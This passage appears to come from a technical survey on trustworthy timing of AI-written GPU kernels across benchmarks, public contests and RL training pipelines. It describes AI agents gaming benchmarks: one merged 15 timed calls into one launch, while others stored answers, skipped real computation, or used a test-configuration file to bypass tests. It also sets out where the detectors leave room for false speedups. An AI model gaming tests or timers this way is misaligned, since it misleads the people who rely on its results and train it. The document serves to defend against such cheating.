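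The harness also has to check that the submission did the work. It can compare a random sample of the outputs with the correct answers, as long as the submission cannot predict which outputs will be sampled. If the submission gets 5% of the calls wrong, a check of 100 outputs misses all the errors only about 0.6% of the time.

### Running the submission on the scoring machine

An outside timer helps only if the submission cannot take over the machine the timer runs on. That risk begins before timing, because building from source can execute commands that the policy wrote. The build therefore needs a sandbox too, with all permitted libraries already installed so it doesn't need internet access. The build does not always need the expensive hardware. KernelZero's server, for example, compiles CUDA code on CPUs before sending it to a GPU.

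Each run should start from a fresh image, a saved copy of the operating system's files and installed software. Files left by an earlier run can change a timing even when nobody is trying to cheat. Wendler and colleagues describe a tool that took 10 seconds longer to start on some machines because of such files, which its developers did not know. BenchExec can give each run its own temporary folder and redirect other writes to memory that is cleared afterwards.

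Containers are a common way to isolate submissions, but they share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a submission escape. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a US government programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models. The test harness ran each team's container inside a virtual machine, which has its own operating system, and blocked access to local and internet data. The virtual machines competed only for interconnect bandwidth. Timing tests should run one submission at a time to avoid that competition too.

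Cutting network access also stops a submission from getting another computer to do its work. If a client on another machine times the code, the scoring machine needs one connection to that client and no others.

The last safeguard is a result channel that the submission cannot write to. With an outside timer, the submission returns only its output, and the trusted process records the time. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build AI tools for biology, uses a similar separation for accuracy scores. It stops the agent and its background processes, then runs the submitted tool in a separate environment with no network connection, under an account that cannot read the private answers. The harness stops any remaining processes before it calculates the final score, and it compares cryptographic fingerprints of the submitted files from before and after the evaluation to detect changes.

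## Hardware counters as a check on the clock

An outside timer can show that a submission finished quickly, but not that it did the work. Hardware performance counters, the processor registers that count events such as instructions and cache misses, can help check whether it did. For example, multiplying two large matrices should produce large counts.

### What counters record and how a harness reads them

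A CPU core has a handful of programmable counters, and software chooses which events they count. If a user requests more events than there are counters, the operating system counts each event for part of the run and scales up the result, so the counts become estimates. GPUs have similar counters for instructions, for data moved to and from memory, and for the share of time each arithmetic unit was busy.

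On Linux, a parent process can have the operating system count events for a child process and everything the child starts. The operating system keeps the totals, so the submission cannot edit them. GPU counts are harder to protect. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, loads a measuring library into the same process as the submission's code, so the submission may be able to interfere with the software that collects the hardware's counts.

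Tracing is a lighter method that records when each GPU kernel started and ended, but doesn't count what happened inside it. According to *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell*, SOL-ExecBench has replaced CUDA events with tracing through CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for profiling tools. The trace covers every stream, so moving work to another stream no longer hides it from the timer.

### Counting instructions instead of seconds

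Instruction counts hardly depend on heat, clock speed or other programs, which makes them a tempting replacement for time. In *Can Hardware Performance Counters Be Trusted?*, Weaver and McKee (2008) counted completed instructions for a standard set of programs on nine x86 processors. Without special preparation, the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.07% of the average, and small changes to the set-up brought it below 0.002%.

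Even so, the counts are not exact. Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2013), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, tested eleven x86 processors and found only a few events that gave the same, correct total every time. Interrupts, for example, can add to the instruction count. These errors matter for replaying a program instruction by instruction, but they are far too small to create a false speedup of 5%.

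The real difficulty is that instructions are not time. On a single core,

running time = instructions × average cycles per instruction ÷ clock frequency.

An optimization can change the second factor as much as the first. Suppose four versions of a program run at 2.5 GHz:

| Version | Instructions (millions) | Cycles per instruction | Cores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 s |
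| Vectorized | 150 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 s |
| Large lookup table | 600 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 s |
| Parallel | 1,040 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.05 s |

The vectorized version handles several numbers with each instruction, so it needs 85% fewer instructions, but each one takes longer, so the time falls by only 40%. The lookup table replaces arithmetic with reads from a table too big for the cache. It runs 40% fewer instructions but takes more than twice as long, because the processor keeps waiting for memory. The parallel version runs slightly more instructions than the original to coordinate the cores, but finishes almost four times as fast. A reward based on instruction counts would rank the parallel version last and the lookup table second. A policy trained on that reward would learn to avoid parallelism and build big tables.

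A simulator can account for caches and still give repeatable results. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measured C++ programs from programming competitions in gem5, a simulator of a complete computer, because timings on ordinary hardware produced spurious improvements. But simulation is much slower than running the program, and it favors code that suits the simulated processor. For most training, counts are more useful for checking clock timings than for replacing them.

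### Fifteen calls in one launch

Timing alone can fail to reveal that a submission is exploiting the benchmark. This happened in a GPU MODE contest on grouped matrix multiplication, in which each call carries out several separate multiplications. The harness called the submission 15 times, timed the calls together and divided by 15. An AI agent's submission exploited this by doing the work of all 15 calls in one kernel launch.

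The GitHub user nataliakokoromyti describes the exploit in *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*. During the first 15 calls, the submission recorded every input and where its result belonged. It then merged the 15 problems into a single launch of 120 multiplications, eight from each call. In later rounds, the first call ran the merged launch, and the other 14 returned its results without doing any work on the GPU.

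GPU MODE's March 2026 analysis, in the news pages of its leaderboard site kernelboard (2026), compares the merged launch with ordinary calls. K is the length of the rows and columns that the kernel multiplies together.

| Benchmark case | One ordinary call | Merged launch for 15 calls | Reported time per call | False speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2048, eight groups | 39.23 µs | 345.98 µs | 23.07 µs | 1.70× |
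| K = 4096, two groups | 21.34 µs | 126.98 µs | 8.47 µs | 2.52× |
| K = 1536, two groups | 18.75 µs | 72.51 µs | 4.83 µs | 3.88× |

nataliakokoromyti describes the reported time as about a fifteenth of the true cost, but the measured gains are much smaller, because the merged launch did do 15 calls' worth of multiplication. What it saved was start-up time. GPU MODE profiled the kernel on a B200 with different numbers of tiles, the blocks into which it divides the output. With one tile it took 19.55 microseconds, nearly all of it preparation. With 148 tiles, one for each of the GPU's processors, it took 24.26. Fifteen separate launches pay for the preparation 15 times, and the merged launch pays once.

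The saving nearly disappears on large problems. In the fourth benchmark case, where K is 7168, the agent's code switched merging off. When GPU MODE forced it on, the launch took 770.43 microseconds instead of 55.49. That is 13.9 times as long for 15 times the work, a gain of about 8%. The agent seems to have worked out where merging was worthwhile.

The merged launch would be useful to someone with 15 problems waiting, and 4.83 microseconds would be a fair average for that use. But the contest was meant to measure calls that arrive one at a time, and the submission could merge those calls only because it had the later inputs in advance.

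The number of launches would have exposed this, because the profiler would show one launch where an honest submission needs at least 15. A total count over the timed period would not have, since the amount of work done was about right. The benchmark therefore has to record counts separately for each call.

Timing each call separately added a lot of overhead. nataliakokoromyti proposed giving each call its own CUDA events, waiting for the GPU after each call, and checking every output. Another contributor, G-structure, tried an early version on a legitimate kernel, and the reported time rose from about 23 to 266 microseconds because the harness was mostly measuring its own waiting. G-structure proposed a check with less overhead, which computes a fingerprint of the output right after a randomly chosen call and again after all the calls have finished. If the fingerprint has changed, the submission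 wrote the answer after the call had returned. With this check, the reported time rose to only 26.6 microseconds.

The fingerprint works against a submission that collects inputs and processes them at the end. This submission had to do that when the harness gave it new copies of the data, using a fallback that recognized the copies by their shapes. In the original version, however, the first call filled in all 15 answers, so they would not change afterwards and the fingerprints would match. To prevent that, the harness must release previously unseen inputs one at a time.

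### Counts as evidence of work

GPU MODE's profile also shows why a count can reveal missing work that the clock does not. Going from one tile to 16 raised the instruction count from 4,601 to 73,616, exactly sixteenfold, while the time went from 19.55 to 19.74 microseconds. A submission that skipped 15 of the 16 tiles would look only 1% faster, but it would have run 94% fewer instructions. (The same figures rule out instruction counts as a measure of speed for this kernel.)

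The harness needs to know roughly what count to expect. For a matrix multiplication, it can calculate the minimum number of arithmetic operations and the minimum amount of data to write. A simpler method is to run the same submission twice on the same input, once untimed to check the answer and once timed, and compare the two counts, which should nearly agree. The eigensolver that stored its answers and the empty CUDA graph would both have failed this test badly.

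A policy could respond by padding its code with pointless instructions. Padding gains nothing when arithmetic limits the kernel's speed, because it takes about as long as the real work. When memory is the limit, extra arithmetic adds almost no time, so the harness should count bytes moved as well as instructions. Counting instructions by type of arithmetic may also reveal a kernel that computes at lower precision than the task requires, which was the most common trick in SOL-ExecBench.

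Huawei's *CANN Bench* times kernels with a profiler on the company's Ascend chips. A submission with correct answers gets no credit for performance, which makes up half of the default score, unless the harness can attribute the run to the submission's own kernel on the chip. This requirement catches code that does the work on the CPU or returns a saved answer without launching anything.

The profiler check does not show how much work the kernel did. A submission could launch a trivial kernel that copies a saved answer to the output, so CANN Bench relies on other rules and checks to exclude this. The profiler's coverage also has gaps. CANN Bench restricts submissions that use several streams because tracking all of them is still unreliable across software versions, and it leaves precompiled machine code for a person to review.

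### The speed-of-light bound

Counters record what happened. The speed-of-light bound gives a limit on what could have happened, and needs only the reported time and a description of the task. Lin and colleagues calculate it for SOL-ExecBench as

T_SOL = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can calculate and move data simultaneously.

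*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) works through the same 4096×4096 matrix multiplication as the Stanford lab, but with 32-bit numbers and the H100's clock locked at 1,500 MHz.

1. The multiplication takes 2 × 4096³ operations, or about 137.4 billion.
2. Reading both inputs once and writing the output once moves about 201 million bytes.
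3. The GPU's peak rate in TF32, a reduced-precision format for multiplying 32-bit matrices, is 494.7 trillion operations per second at 1,980 MHz. At 1,500 MHz that falls to 374.8 trillion. Memory bandwidth stays at 3.35 trillion bytes per second.
4. The arithmetic therefore needs at least 0.367 milliseconds and the data movement at least 0.060, so the bound is 0.367 milliseconds.

The bound depends on the clock speed and the arithmetic precision. If the GPU were running at 1,980 MHz, the bound would be 0.278 milliseconds, and a harness that assumed 1,500 MHz could wrongly flag a legitimate kernel as cheating. Sixteen-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast on this GPU, which lowers the bound at 1,500 MHz to 0.183 milliseconds. Hari and colleagues let their agents use 16-bit arithmetic, so they use this lower figure to check for cheating.

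CANN Bench calculates a more detailed bound. It treats the Ascend chip as six units that work at the same time, two for calculation and four for moving data. For each possible implementation of the task, it calculates how long the unit that takes longest would need, and the shortest of these times is the bound. Data movement sets the limit in 63% of its 1,060 test cases and the matrix unit in 11%, so a bound based on arithmetic alone would often be far too low.

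CANN Bench describes its limit as one that no real implementation can beat, but this holds only for a given amount of work, and a different algorithm may need less. Hari and colleagues found an extreme example in KernelBench, where one task multiplies matrices, takes a maximum and then subtracts an average, which always gives zero. A kernel that just writes zeros is correct for every input and takes far less time than the bound. Language models often found this shortcut. Hari and colleagues excluded the task, though they conceded that the shortcut could be called a valid optimization.

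Lin and colleagues treat a time below the bound as a reason for an audit, which may find a fault in the submission or in the bound. Their tool uses only the data's dimensions, so it cannot account for savings from repeated or structured values.

They also build the bound into the score. If T_b is the baseline's time and T_k the submission's,

score = 1 ÷ (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) ÷ (T_b − T_SOL)).

A submission scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the bound. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a bound of 50, a submission that takes 80 microseconds scores 0.63. A false reading of 55 would raise the score to 0.91, or 1.45 times as much, and would raise the measured speedup by the same factor. A false reading of 10 would score 5, because the score keeps rising as the time falls below the bound. A training system that used this score would have to reject such readings before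 calculating the score.

### How much cheating the bound catches

Hari and colleagues tested the bound as an alarm on 59 KernelBench tasks. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) each worked on them under several set-ups, with 40 attempts per task. Some set-ups let the model write in a compact language, µCUTLASS, that a compiler turned into GPU code. Afterwards, every attempt went through three checks:

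- The first flagged any running time more than 10% below the 16-bit bound.
- The second gave a language model the code, the reference program and a report on the work the task should require, and asked whether the code was gaming the benchmark.
- The third searched the profiler's log for the names of the kernels that had run, and flagged attempts in which all of them came from existing libraries.

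The alarm rarely went off, because most gaming attempts were not fast enough to break the bound. The three checks together removed between 7 and 314 attempts per set-up. For GPT-5.2 with µCUTLASS, the average speedup over PyTorch was 2.85× after filtering and would have been 5.34× without it. Most of the difference came from attempts that the language model had flagged. The filtered average therefore depends on the model's judgement, and a few of its categories are debatable. One covers kernels that relabel a matrix as transposed without moving the data, which Hari and colleagues accept would be fine in some applications.

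The report on the expected work may have been more useful than the alarm, because it gave the reviewing model something specific to compare the code with. Hari and colleagues did not measure how well the reviewer would have done without the report, but they did test whether instructions could replace the checks. Telling GPT-5-mini with µCUTLASS not to rely on libraries or game the benchmark cut library-only attempts from 345 to 51, but flagged gaming rose from 50 to 95.

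For the matrix multiplication, the alarm goes off below about 0.165 milliseconds. If a TF32 kernel actually takes 0.40 milliseconds, a timing trick could make it appear to take 0.17, a false speedup of 2.35×, without triggering the alarm. Across all 59 tasks, the best kernels that passed the checks averaged 3.91× over PyTorch, and the bound corresponds to 7.46×. On average, a trick could have nearly halved the measured times of even the best kernels before they reached the bound.

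Slower kernels leave more room for a false time to stay above the physical bound. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound, and a kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the bound. A policy early in training will mostly write kernels that are far from the bound. This kind of bound also could not have caught the merged launch in GPU MODE's contest. The GPU did all the multiplications in the time measured, so the average time per call could not fall below the physical minimum.

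The alarm is still worth having because it needs almost no resources and works even when the trick isn't known in advance. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that physically impossible scores were among the exploits that got past a contest's verifier.

### Overhead and access

Counting events on a CPU adds little overhead, so the harness can count during the timed run. Detailed GPU profiling adds more, because the hardware cannot collect all the requested counts at once and Nsight Compute often has to run a kernel several times. Hari and colleagues report one run in which compiling, running and profiling took 79% of the total time and calls to the language model took 21%, but they don't give a separate figure for profiling.

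A harness can save time by profiling only some submissions, such as those with unusually high rewards. It can also collect the counts in a separate run from the timed one, but a submission that detects the profiler could then do the full work only in the profiled run. Comparing the two runs' times might expose this, but profiling itself changes the time, so only a large discrepancy would be convincing.

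Hari and colleagues avoid the second run by measuring with Nsight Compute's kernel times. These exclude the time spent launching kernels, which makes short kernels easier to compare, but they also exclude any work the submission does on the CPU. A submission that moved its calculation there would appear to take almost no time, so a harness that relies on kernel times also needs a wall clock or a rule like CANN Bench's.

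Many harnesses cannot read the counters. Cloud providers often hide them from virtual machines, and NVIDIA's driver can restrict GPU counters to administrators, because one program could use them to spy on another. An operator who controls the scoring machine can give the harness access and withhold it from the submission. On a virtual machine without counters, the harness can still apply the speed-of-light bound.

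## Competitions that score submissions on separate machines

In public contests for fast code, entrants develop on one set of machines and the organisers build and time the code on another, much as in a re-benchmark. AI agents now write many of the entries, so the contests give some idea of how well remote scoring works on code written to win.

### The FlashInfer contest

The developers of FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for running language models, held a contest for AI-generated kernels at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems. The contest received 245 submissions, according to *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Entrants wrote kernels for NVIDIA's B200 in three tracks: mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model; sparse attention, in which the model uses only some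 of the earlier tokens; and gated delta net, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead.

The organisers judged fully automatic entries separately from those in which people guided the agent. Kamahori and colleagues won the fully automatic category for gated delta net and came second in the guided one. No human wrote or edited any of their kernels. According to *FastKernels* (2026), another fully automatic entry came first for mixture-of-experts.

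turingmotors' *mlsys2026-flashinfer-competition*, a copy of the organisers' starter kit, shows the submission path. Entrants wrote a kernel from a template and tested it on their own GPU or on a B200 at Modal, a cloud company. A script packed the source files together, and the entrant committed them to a Git repository and tagged the version to be judged. The organisers' evaluator then built and ran that version.

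The contest page of FlashInfer (2026) states that scores from Modal were for reference only, because nobody could lock the clock frequency there. Official scores came from bare-metal machines, which are physical servers used without a virtual machine. The organisers planned an official evaluation every two weeks and a final one after the deadline. Entrants had 13 weeks, enough for about six rounds, so an agent could learn something about the official machines from its scores, but only slowly.

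Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* that a kernel's score was its average speedup across all the test workloads, or zero if it failed the correctness check on any of them. In the two tracks that required two kernels, the organisers averaged the two scores, so leaving out one kernel roughly halved the result.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, even a rare error can reduce a kernel's score to zero. By default, the harness tried three random inputs per workload. After submitting, Shui and colleagues ran many more trials and found that one of their sparse-attention kernels occasionally failed. That kernel had 128 workloads, so one evaluation involved 384 trials. A kernel that fails one trial in a thousand would pass such an evaluation 68% of the time and score zero the other 32%. It could easily pass in the cloud and fail on bare metal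 even if the machines were identical.

### A cloud speedup that disappeared

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2026) published the clearest comparison of cloud and official timings in *Technical Report*. Their guided entry for gated delta net finished outside the top three. Its decode kernel, which handles one new token at a time, was nearly twice as fast as FlashInfer's own kernel on Modal (14.8 microseconds versus 29.3), but slower in an extra round on the official B200 (8.12 microseconds versus 6.55).

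The unlocked clock is an unlikely cause. Locking a clock usually makes kernels slower, yet both kernels were faster on the official machine. A change in clock speed would also have had a much smaller and more even effect, but FlashInfer's time fell by a factor of 4.5 and the entrants' by 1.8.

Shui and colleagues, who came third in the same category, also used B200s from Modal, but they copied the official measurement procedure. They ran each workload in isolation and read the kernel times through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface. They measured a time for FlashInfer's decode kernel that was within 6% of the official time.

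| Measurement of the decode kernels | FlashInfer's kernel | Entrants' kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, Modal | 29.3 µs | 14.8 µs | 1.98× |
| Shin and colleagues, official B200 | 6.55 µs | 8.12 µs | about 0.8× |
| Shui and colleagues, Modal with official-style timing | 6.94 µs | 6.20 µs | 1.12× |

Two procedures therefore gave 29.3 and 6.94 microseconds on the same kind of GPU from the same cloud company. The teams may have used different versions of the baseline, and Shin and colleagues stress that theirs was not a controlled experiment. Still, the timing method probably explains most of the reversal. Shin and colleagues' Modal timings may have included CPU work around each launch, and more of it for FlashInfer's kernel than for their own. They note that the winning team in their category had a separate timer that excluded such overhead.

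If that explanation is right, much of the false speedup would have remained if the code had been moved to bare metal but timed the same way. Shin and colleagues had started taking the median of five runs because Modal's timings were noisy, but that would not have removed the false speedup either.

They also think that the lack of a trusted timer made larger redesigns harder to judge. It was not the main reason they lost, though. Their prefill kernel, which processes a whole prompt, handled tokens one by one and took 239 microseconds. The kernel from Shui and colleagues handled tokens in blocks and took 52 microseconds.

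The two teams disagree about which baseline the official scores use. Shin and colleagues, citing the contest's FAQ, write that their score of 1.58× was relative to a simple reference program. Shui and colleagues give a formula that uses FlashInfer's optimized kernels as the baseline. The second account fits the measured times better. Shui and colleagues measured about 49 milliseconds for the PyTorch decode reference, so the 9.3-microsecond kernel in the other team's final entry would have scored about 5,300× against it. Against FlashInfer's kernels, that entry would have scored roughly 0.75× for decode and 3× for prefill, an average of 1.9×, which is much closer to the official 1.58×.

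### The same kernels at two clock speeds

NVIDIA's site for SOL-ExecBench allows a cleaner comparison, because entrants can run the benchmark's own harness on their own GPUs. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran over a thousand kernel-writing agent sessions at once. On 11 November 2026, its kernels ranked first on three of the site's public leaderboards. Amazon's B200s ran with unlocked clocks at up to 1,965 MHz, while the site locks its B200s at 1,500 MHz.

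Over all 235 problems, the average speedup was 5.30× with Amazon's timings and 4.47× with the site's. The second figure uses Amazon's timings for 26 problems, so on the other 209 Amazon's speedups were about 21% higher than the site's. Clock speed alone could produce a gap of that size, because the faster clock can make a kernel limited by arithmetic up to 31% faster, though it helps one limited by memory much less.

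The gap arose because each local speedup compared times from two different machines. NVIDIA publishes the baseline's running times but has not released the baseline program. Qu and colleagues therefore divided a published time by a time from their own faster-clocked GPU. Timing both programs on that GPU would have cancelled much of the difference.

The same kernel code measured 13.69× at Amazon and 11.03× on the site. The gap varies between kernels, so the team estimated official scores with a calibration rather than a single correction factor. The agents never saw the calibration or any official score, and their reward came only from local timings. But people used the public standings to decide which kernels to submit and which problems should get more computing power, so some information still flowed back from the scoring machine.

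Differences in the build environment can matter more than differences in speed. The site rejected three submissions for that same problem because they took longer than 300 seconds to compile, although two of them had compiled in under three minutes on Amazon's machines. The rejected code contained dozens of variants in 41 to 71 source files, while the 11.03× version had only four files. When Qu and colleagues compiled the rejected versions one file at a time with an empty cache, as the site appears to do, each took at least 1,965 seconds. In training, a fast, correct program that exceeded a limit like this would get no reward, so the policy needs to be able to test the build under the same conditions during the episode.

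### KernelBot and KernelGuard

GPU MODE's contests give entrants much more contact with the scoring machines. They run on KernelBot, an open-source platform that launched in March 2025. *KernelBot* reports over 25,000 submissions in the platform's first two competitions and describes a design that avoids slow start-ups so entrants can work interactively. GPU MODE publishes all submitted code after each competition.

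The evaluation code is public, which lets an entrant study the harness, look for a weakness and try it. The eigensolver with stored answers reached first place in a GPU MODE contest even though it ran on the contest's hardware. Baslak and colleagues built KernelGuard to catch such submissions, and it has three layers:

- Static rules, initially written by experts, look for known tricks in the source code.
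- Physical limits flag scores that the hardware could not have achieved.
- A language model with access to tools looks for new tricks, and its most confident findings become new static rules.

The last step keeps costs down, because a rule can catch the next copy of a trick without another call to the model. The GitHub user SinatrasC publishes the rule-based part as *KernelGuard*, which reads a submission's source code and can run as a service for KernelBot. Its strict setting catches more hacks and is meant for manual review.

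Baslak and colleagues tested the system in three live competitions for AMD GPUs. Before they added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacked. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were, compared with the roughly 1,400 there would have been at the earlier rate. The two periods lasted 32 days in total.

Random variation would be unlikely to cause a drop that large if submissions were independent, but in a contest they are not. An agent that finds a working trick may send hundreds of versions of it, so a few entrants could account for many of the 4,889. The rate would then fall if those entrants left or changed tactics for some other reason. Entrants also learn from each other as a contest goes on, and they behave differently near a deadline.

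Even if KernelGuard caused the whole drop, the comparison cannot show which layer was responsible. The static rules might have caused nearly all of it, or the model might have been essential because it kept supplying new rules. Logging which layer caught each hack would help, but it would miss hacks that entrants never attempted because they expected to be caught. A better test would randomly assign entrants to different combinations of layers.

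The measured rate also depends on how well the researchers recognize hacks. Once a detector is running, entrants have a reason to use tricks that it misses, and undetected hacks are counted as honest submissions. If half of the hacks in the second period went undetected, the true rate would be about 0.74%, still well below 3.45%. The researchers would have to miss far more than half of the hacks for poor detection to explain the whole drop.

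The study provides evidence about inspecting submissions, not about running them on separate machines. Entrants were already sending their code to KernelBot's machines when the rate was 3.45%, and none of KernelGuard's three layers reduces noise on a machine or steadies its clock. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues lock the clocks and also have a language model read every submission before it runs.

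### Sixth on one leaderboard, eighteenth on another

GPU MODE's contest on grouped matrix multiplication, in which an agent merged 15 calls into a single launch, had two B200 leaderboards. One entrant's kernel placed 6th on the NVIDIA leaderboard and 18th on the Modal one. The gap may reflect different entrants rather than different machines. If 12 people with faster kernels entered only the Modal leaderboard, the kernel would rank 12 places lower there even if its running time were the same on both.

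Learning anything about the machines would require comparing the times of kernels that appeared on both leaderboards with the same source code. Even for these kernels, rank would be a poor measure. A tiny timing difference can move a kernel several places when many entries are within 1% of each other, while a kernel far ahead of the rest can run 10% slower and stay first.

### What a contest leaves untested

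Contests show that remote scoring is practical on a large scale. The AMD competitions averaged about 5,700 submissions a day over 32 days. Contests also reveal tricks that the organisers had not anticipated, and published code lets outsiders investigate disputed results. *JustGoal* (2026), for example, re-timed kernels from the FlashInfer contest in one uniform environment, clearing the GPU's cache before each measurement.

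The rate of hacking in a contest does not predict the rate in training, because entrants may avoid an obvious trick for fear of disqualification or embarrassment.

These contests also don't isolate the effect of a dedicated machine. In the FlashInfer comparison, the host, the clock settings and probably the timing method all changed at once. A controlled experiment would run the same submissions through one harness on a shared cloud GPU and on a quiet bare-metal GPU, testing the bare-metal one with its clock locked and unlocked. It would then repeat the runs with a different timer. The submissions could come from the code GPU MODE publishes, and rerunning those already identified as hacks would show which false speedups disappear on the quiet machine.

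## Separate measuring machines in RL training, and what they cost

A contest can take days to rank submissions, but in RL training a thousand submissions may each have to be given a reward before every model update. Several teams have therefore moved the measuring onto dedicated hardware.

### Pools that serve the agent during the episode

*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model to write GPU kernels. The model edits and compiles its code in a CPU-only container. To check or time a kernel, it runs a script that sends the job to a pool of 128 NVIDIA H20 GPUs, where each job has exclusive use of its resources. File permissions stop the model from changing the script. Each of the 150 training steps used 1,024 episodes of up to 150 turns.

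The reward has four levels:

- −1 if the output is wrong
- 1 if the output is right but the kernel is not more than 5% faster than PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode
- 2 if it takes over 5% less time than eager mode
- 3 if it also takes over 5% less time than torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimizer

If eager mode takes 10 milliseconds and torch.compile takes 8, a kernel needs to run in under 9.5 milliseconds to earn a reward of 2 and under 7.6 to earn 3. A kernel that takes 7 milliseconds earns 3, and so does one that a faulty timer records at 0.1. The levels cap the reward for a false speedup, but a correct kernel that is no faster than PyTorch can still triple its reward by exploiting the timer.

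Dai and colleagues also trained a version with the raw speedup over torch.compile as the reward. It was nearly as good at writing correct kernels (96.8% of KernelBench tasks against 98.8%), but it beat torch.compile on only 60.4% of tasks, compared with 96.8% for the stepped reward. Its average speedup was 1.25×, compared with 2.11×. Dai and colleagues blame timing outliers and a bias towards easy kernels, where large speedups are easier to achieve. The stepped reward addresses both problems at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from noise. The scores also use the fastest version from each episode of up to 200 turns, so lucky timings may inflate them (the winner's curse).

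Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, built a similar service called KernelGYM. A central server assigns jobs to workers. Each GPU has one worker, which runs one job at a time. Generated kernels often crash the GPU's software, so every job gets a new process, and the worker that starts it never uses CUDA itself. A monitor restarts dead workers and reassigns their unfinished jobs to others. The reward for a correct kernel is 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, so a false 15× speedup earns 4 rather than 16.

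KernelGYM also records which kernels run. One model had written a kernel in Triton, never called it, and skipped the real computation in the mode that the harness timed. KernelGYM now times both of PyTorch's modes, training and evaluation, and treats a submission as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel in either mode.

Other teams divide the hardware in much the same way. *MusaCoder* (2026), which targets GPUs from the Chinese company Moore Threads, runs compilation and GPU execution on separate workers connected by a queue. *LEAP* (2026) trained its model on eight B200s and checked the kernels on two servers with eight A100s each, which is two measuring GPUs for every training GPU.

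CUDA Agent and KernelGYM use their dedicated pools to time the policy's code during the episode, not to perform a hidden rerun. The policy sees each timing, revises the code and resubmits it, so it can find out by trial and error what the harness does not detect.

### Grading after the episode

Some reinforcement learning pipelines use hidden grading on a separate machine, mostly for bug fixes. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's version. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies them in a separate sandbox built from the same image, and runs the tests there. The patch leaves out test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports the same separation, plus a language model that checks passing submissions for cheating. The same setup would re-benchmark optimized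 code if a timing harness replaced the tests and an otherwise idle machine replaced the sandbox.

*BenchShield* (2026) found that such a separation by itself removed most of the exposed routes to a false reward in the benchmarks studied, without calling a model. It did not fix weak tests or graders that award a pass when a check fails to run.

Kernel-writing systems seldom report anything like this. In November 2026 Qu and colleagues surveyed 25 of them and listed the measures against cheating that each one reports. Six have no entry. Among the six that train a model, the entries are:

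| System | Reported measure |
|---|---|
| Kevin | Zero reward for using PyTorch or leaving out CUDA |
| CUDA-L1 | Fixes for tricks found in training, including the timing of extra streams |
| CUDA Agent | Automated verification and profiling |
| TritonRL | Several layers of verification |
| Kernel-Smith | A separate evaluation service for each type of hardware |
| TTT-Discover | Review by contest organisers |

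None of the entries mentions a second timing on a machine hidden from the policy. However, the entries are only a few words long and omit details such as CUDA-L1's check on a second GPU and CUDA Agent's file permissions. The closest match is DuoDiscover, a search system that does not train its model. It lets agents work against stand-in measurements that are easier to run, and checks those measurements against the real objective.

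### How long the timing takes

CUDA-L1's protocol times each submission for 30 minutes. At CUDA Agent's scale of 1,024 submissions per training step, that would take 512 GPU-hours per step, or four hours on 128 GPUs.

SOL-ExecBench's protocol is far shorter, at 180 runs per workload including warm-up. Its problems have about 16 workloads each, so a submission needs about 2,880 runs, which take 2.88 seconds at 1 millisecond per run. Each of the 128 GPUs would handle eight submissions, which would take about 23 seconds in total.

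| Timing of each final submission | Per submission | One step on 128 GPUs | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 min | 4 h | 25 days |
| 180 runs × 16 workloads, 100 ms per run | 4.8 min | 38 min | 4 days |
| 180 runs × 16 workloads, 1 ms per run | 2.9 s | 23 s | 58 min |
| 5 runs × 16 workloads, 1 ms per run | 0.08 s | 0.6 s | 1.6 min |

These figures leave out compiling, clearing the cache and starting processes. If the baseline is no faster than the submission, timing both at least doubles the figures. The kernel's running time matters as much as the protocol. CUDA Agent's training tasks took between 1 and 100 milliseconds in eager mode, which is the range between the third row and the second.

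Timings during the episode use much more machine time than the final rerun. If the policy triggers 50 timings per episode with the short protocol, they take about 19 minutes per training step on the pool, and the final rerun adds 2%.

The rerun pool can therefore be small if it uses the short protocol. In *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to fix software bugs, a training step took about an hour. The short protocol needs 49 minutes of GPU time for 1,024 submissions, so at that pace one scoring GPU could just keep up if nothing else took any time. CUDA-L1's protocol would need 512 GPUs running constantly.

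### The overheads around it

It is a large assumption that nothing else takes any time. Early in Amazon's search for fast kernels, Qu and colleagues found that every GPU was reserved, with about five jobs waiting for each, while the GPUs were only 13% busy. The harness reserved a GPU for the whole job, including the build on the CPU and the 12 to 15 seconds it took to start a command shell. With 15 seconds of such overhead per submission, the 23 seconds on the 128-GPU pool would become 143, and scoring would need six GPUs instead of one.

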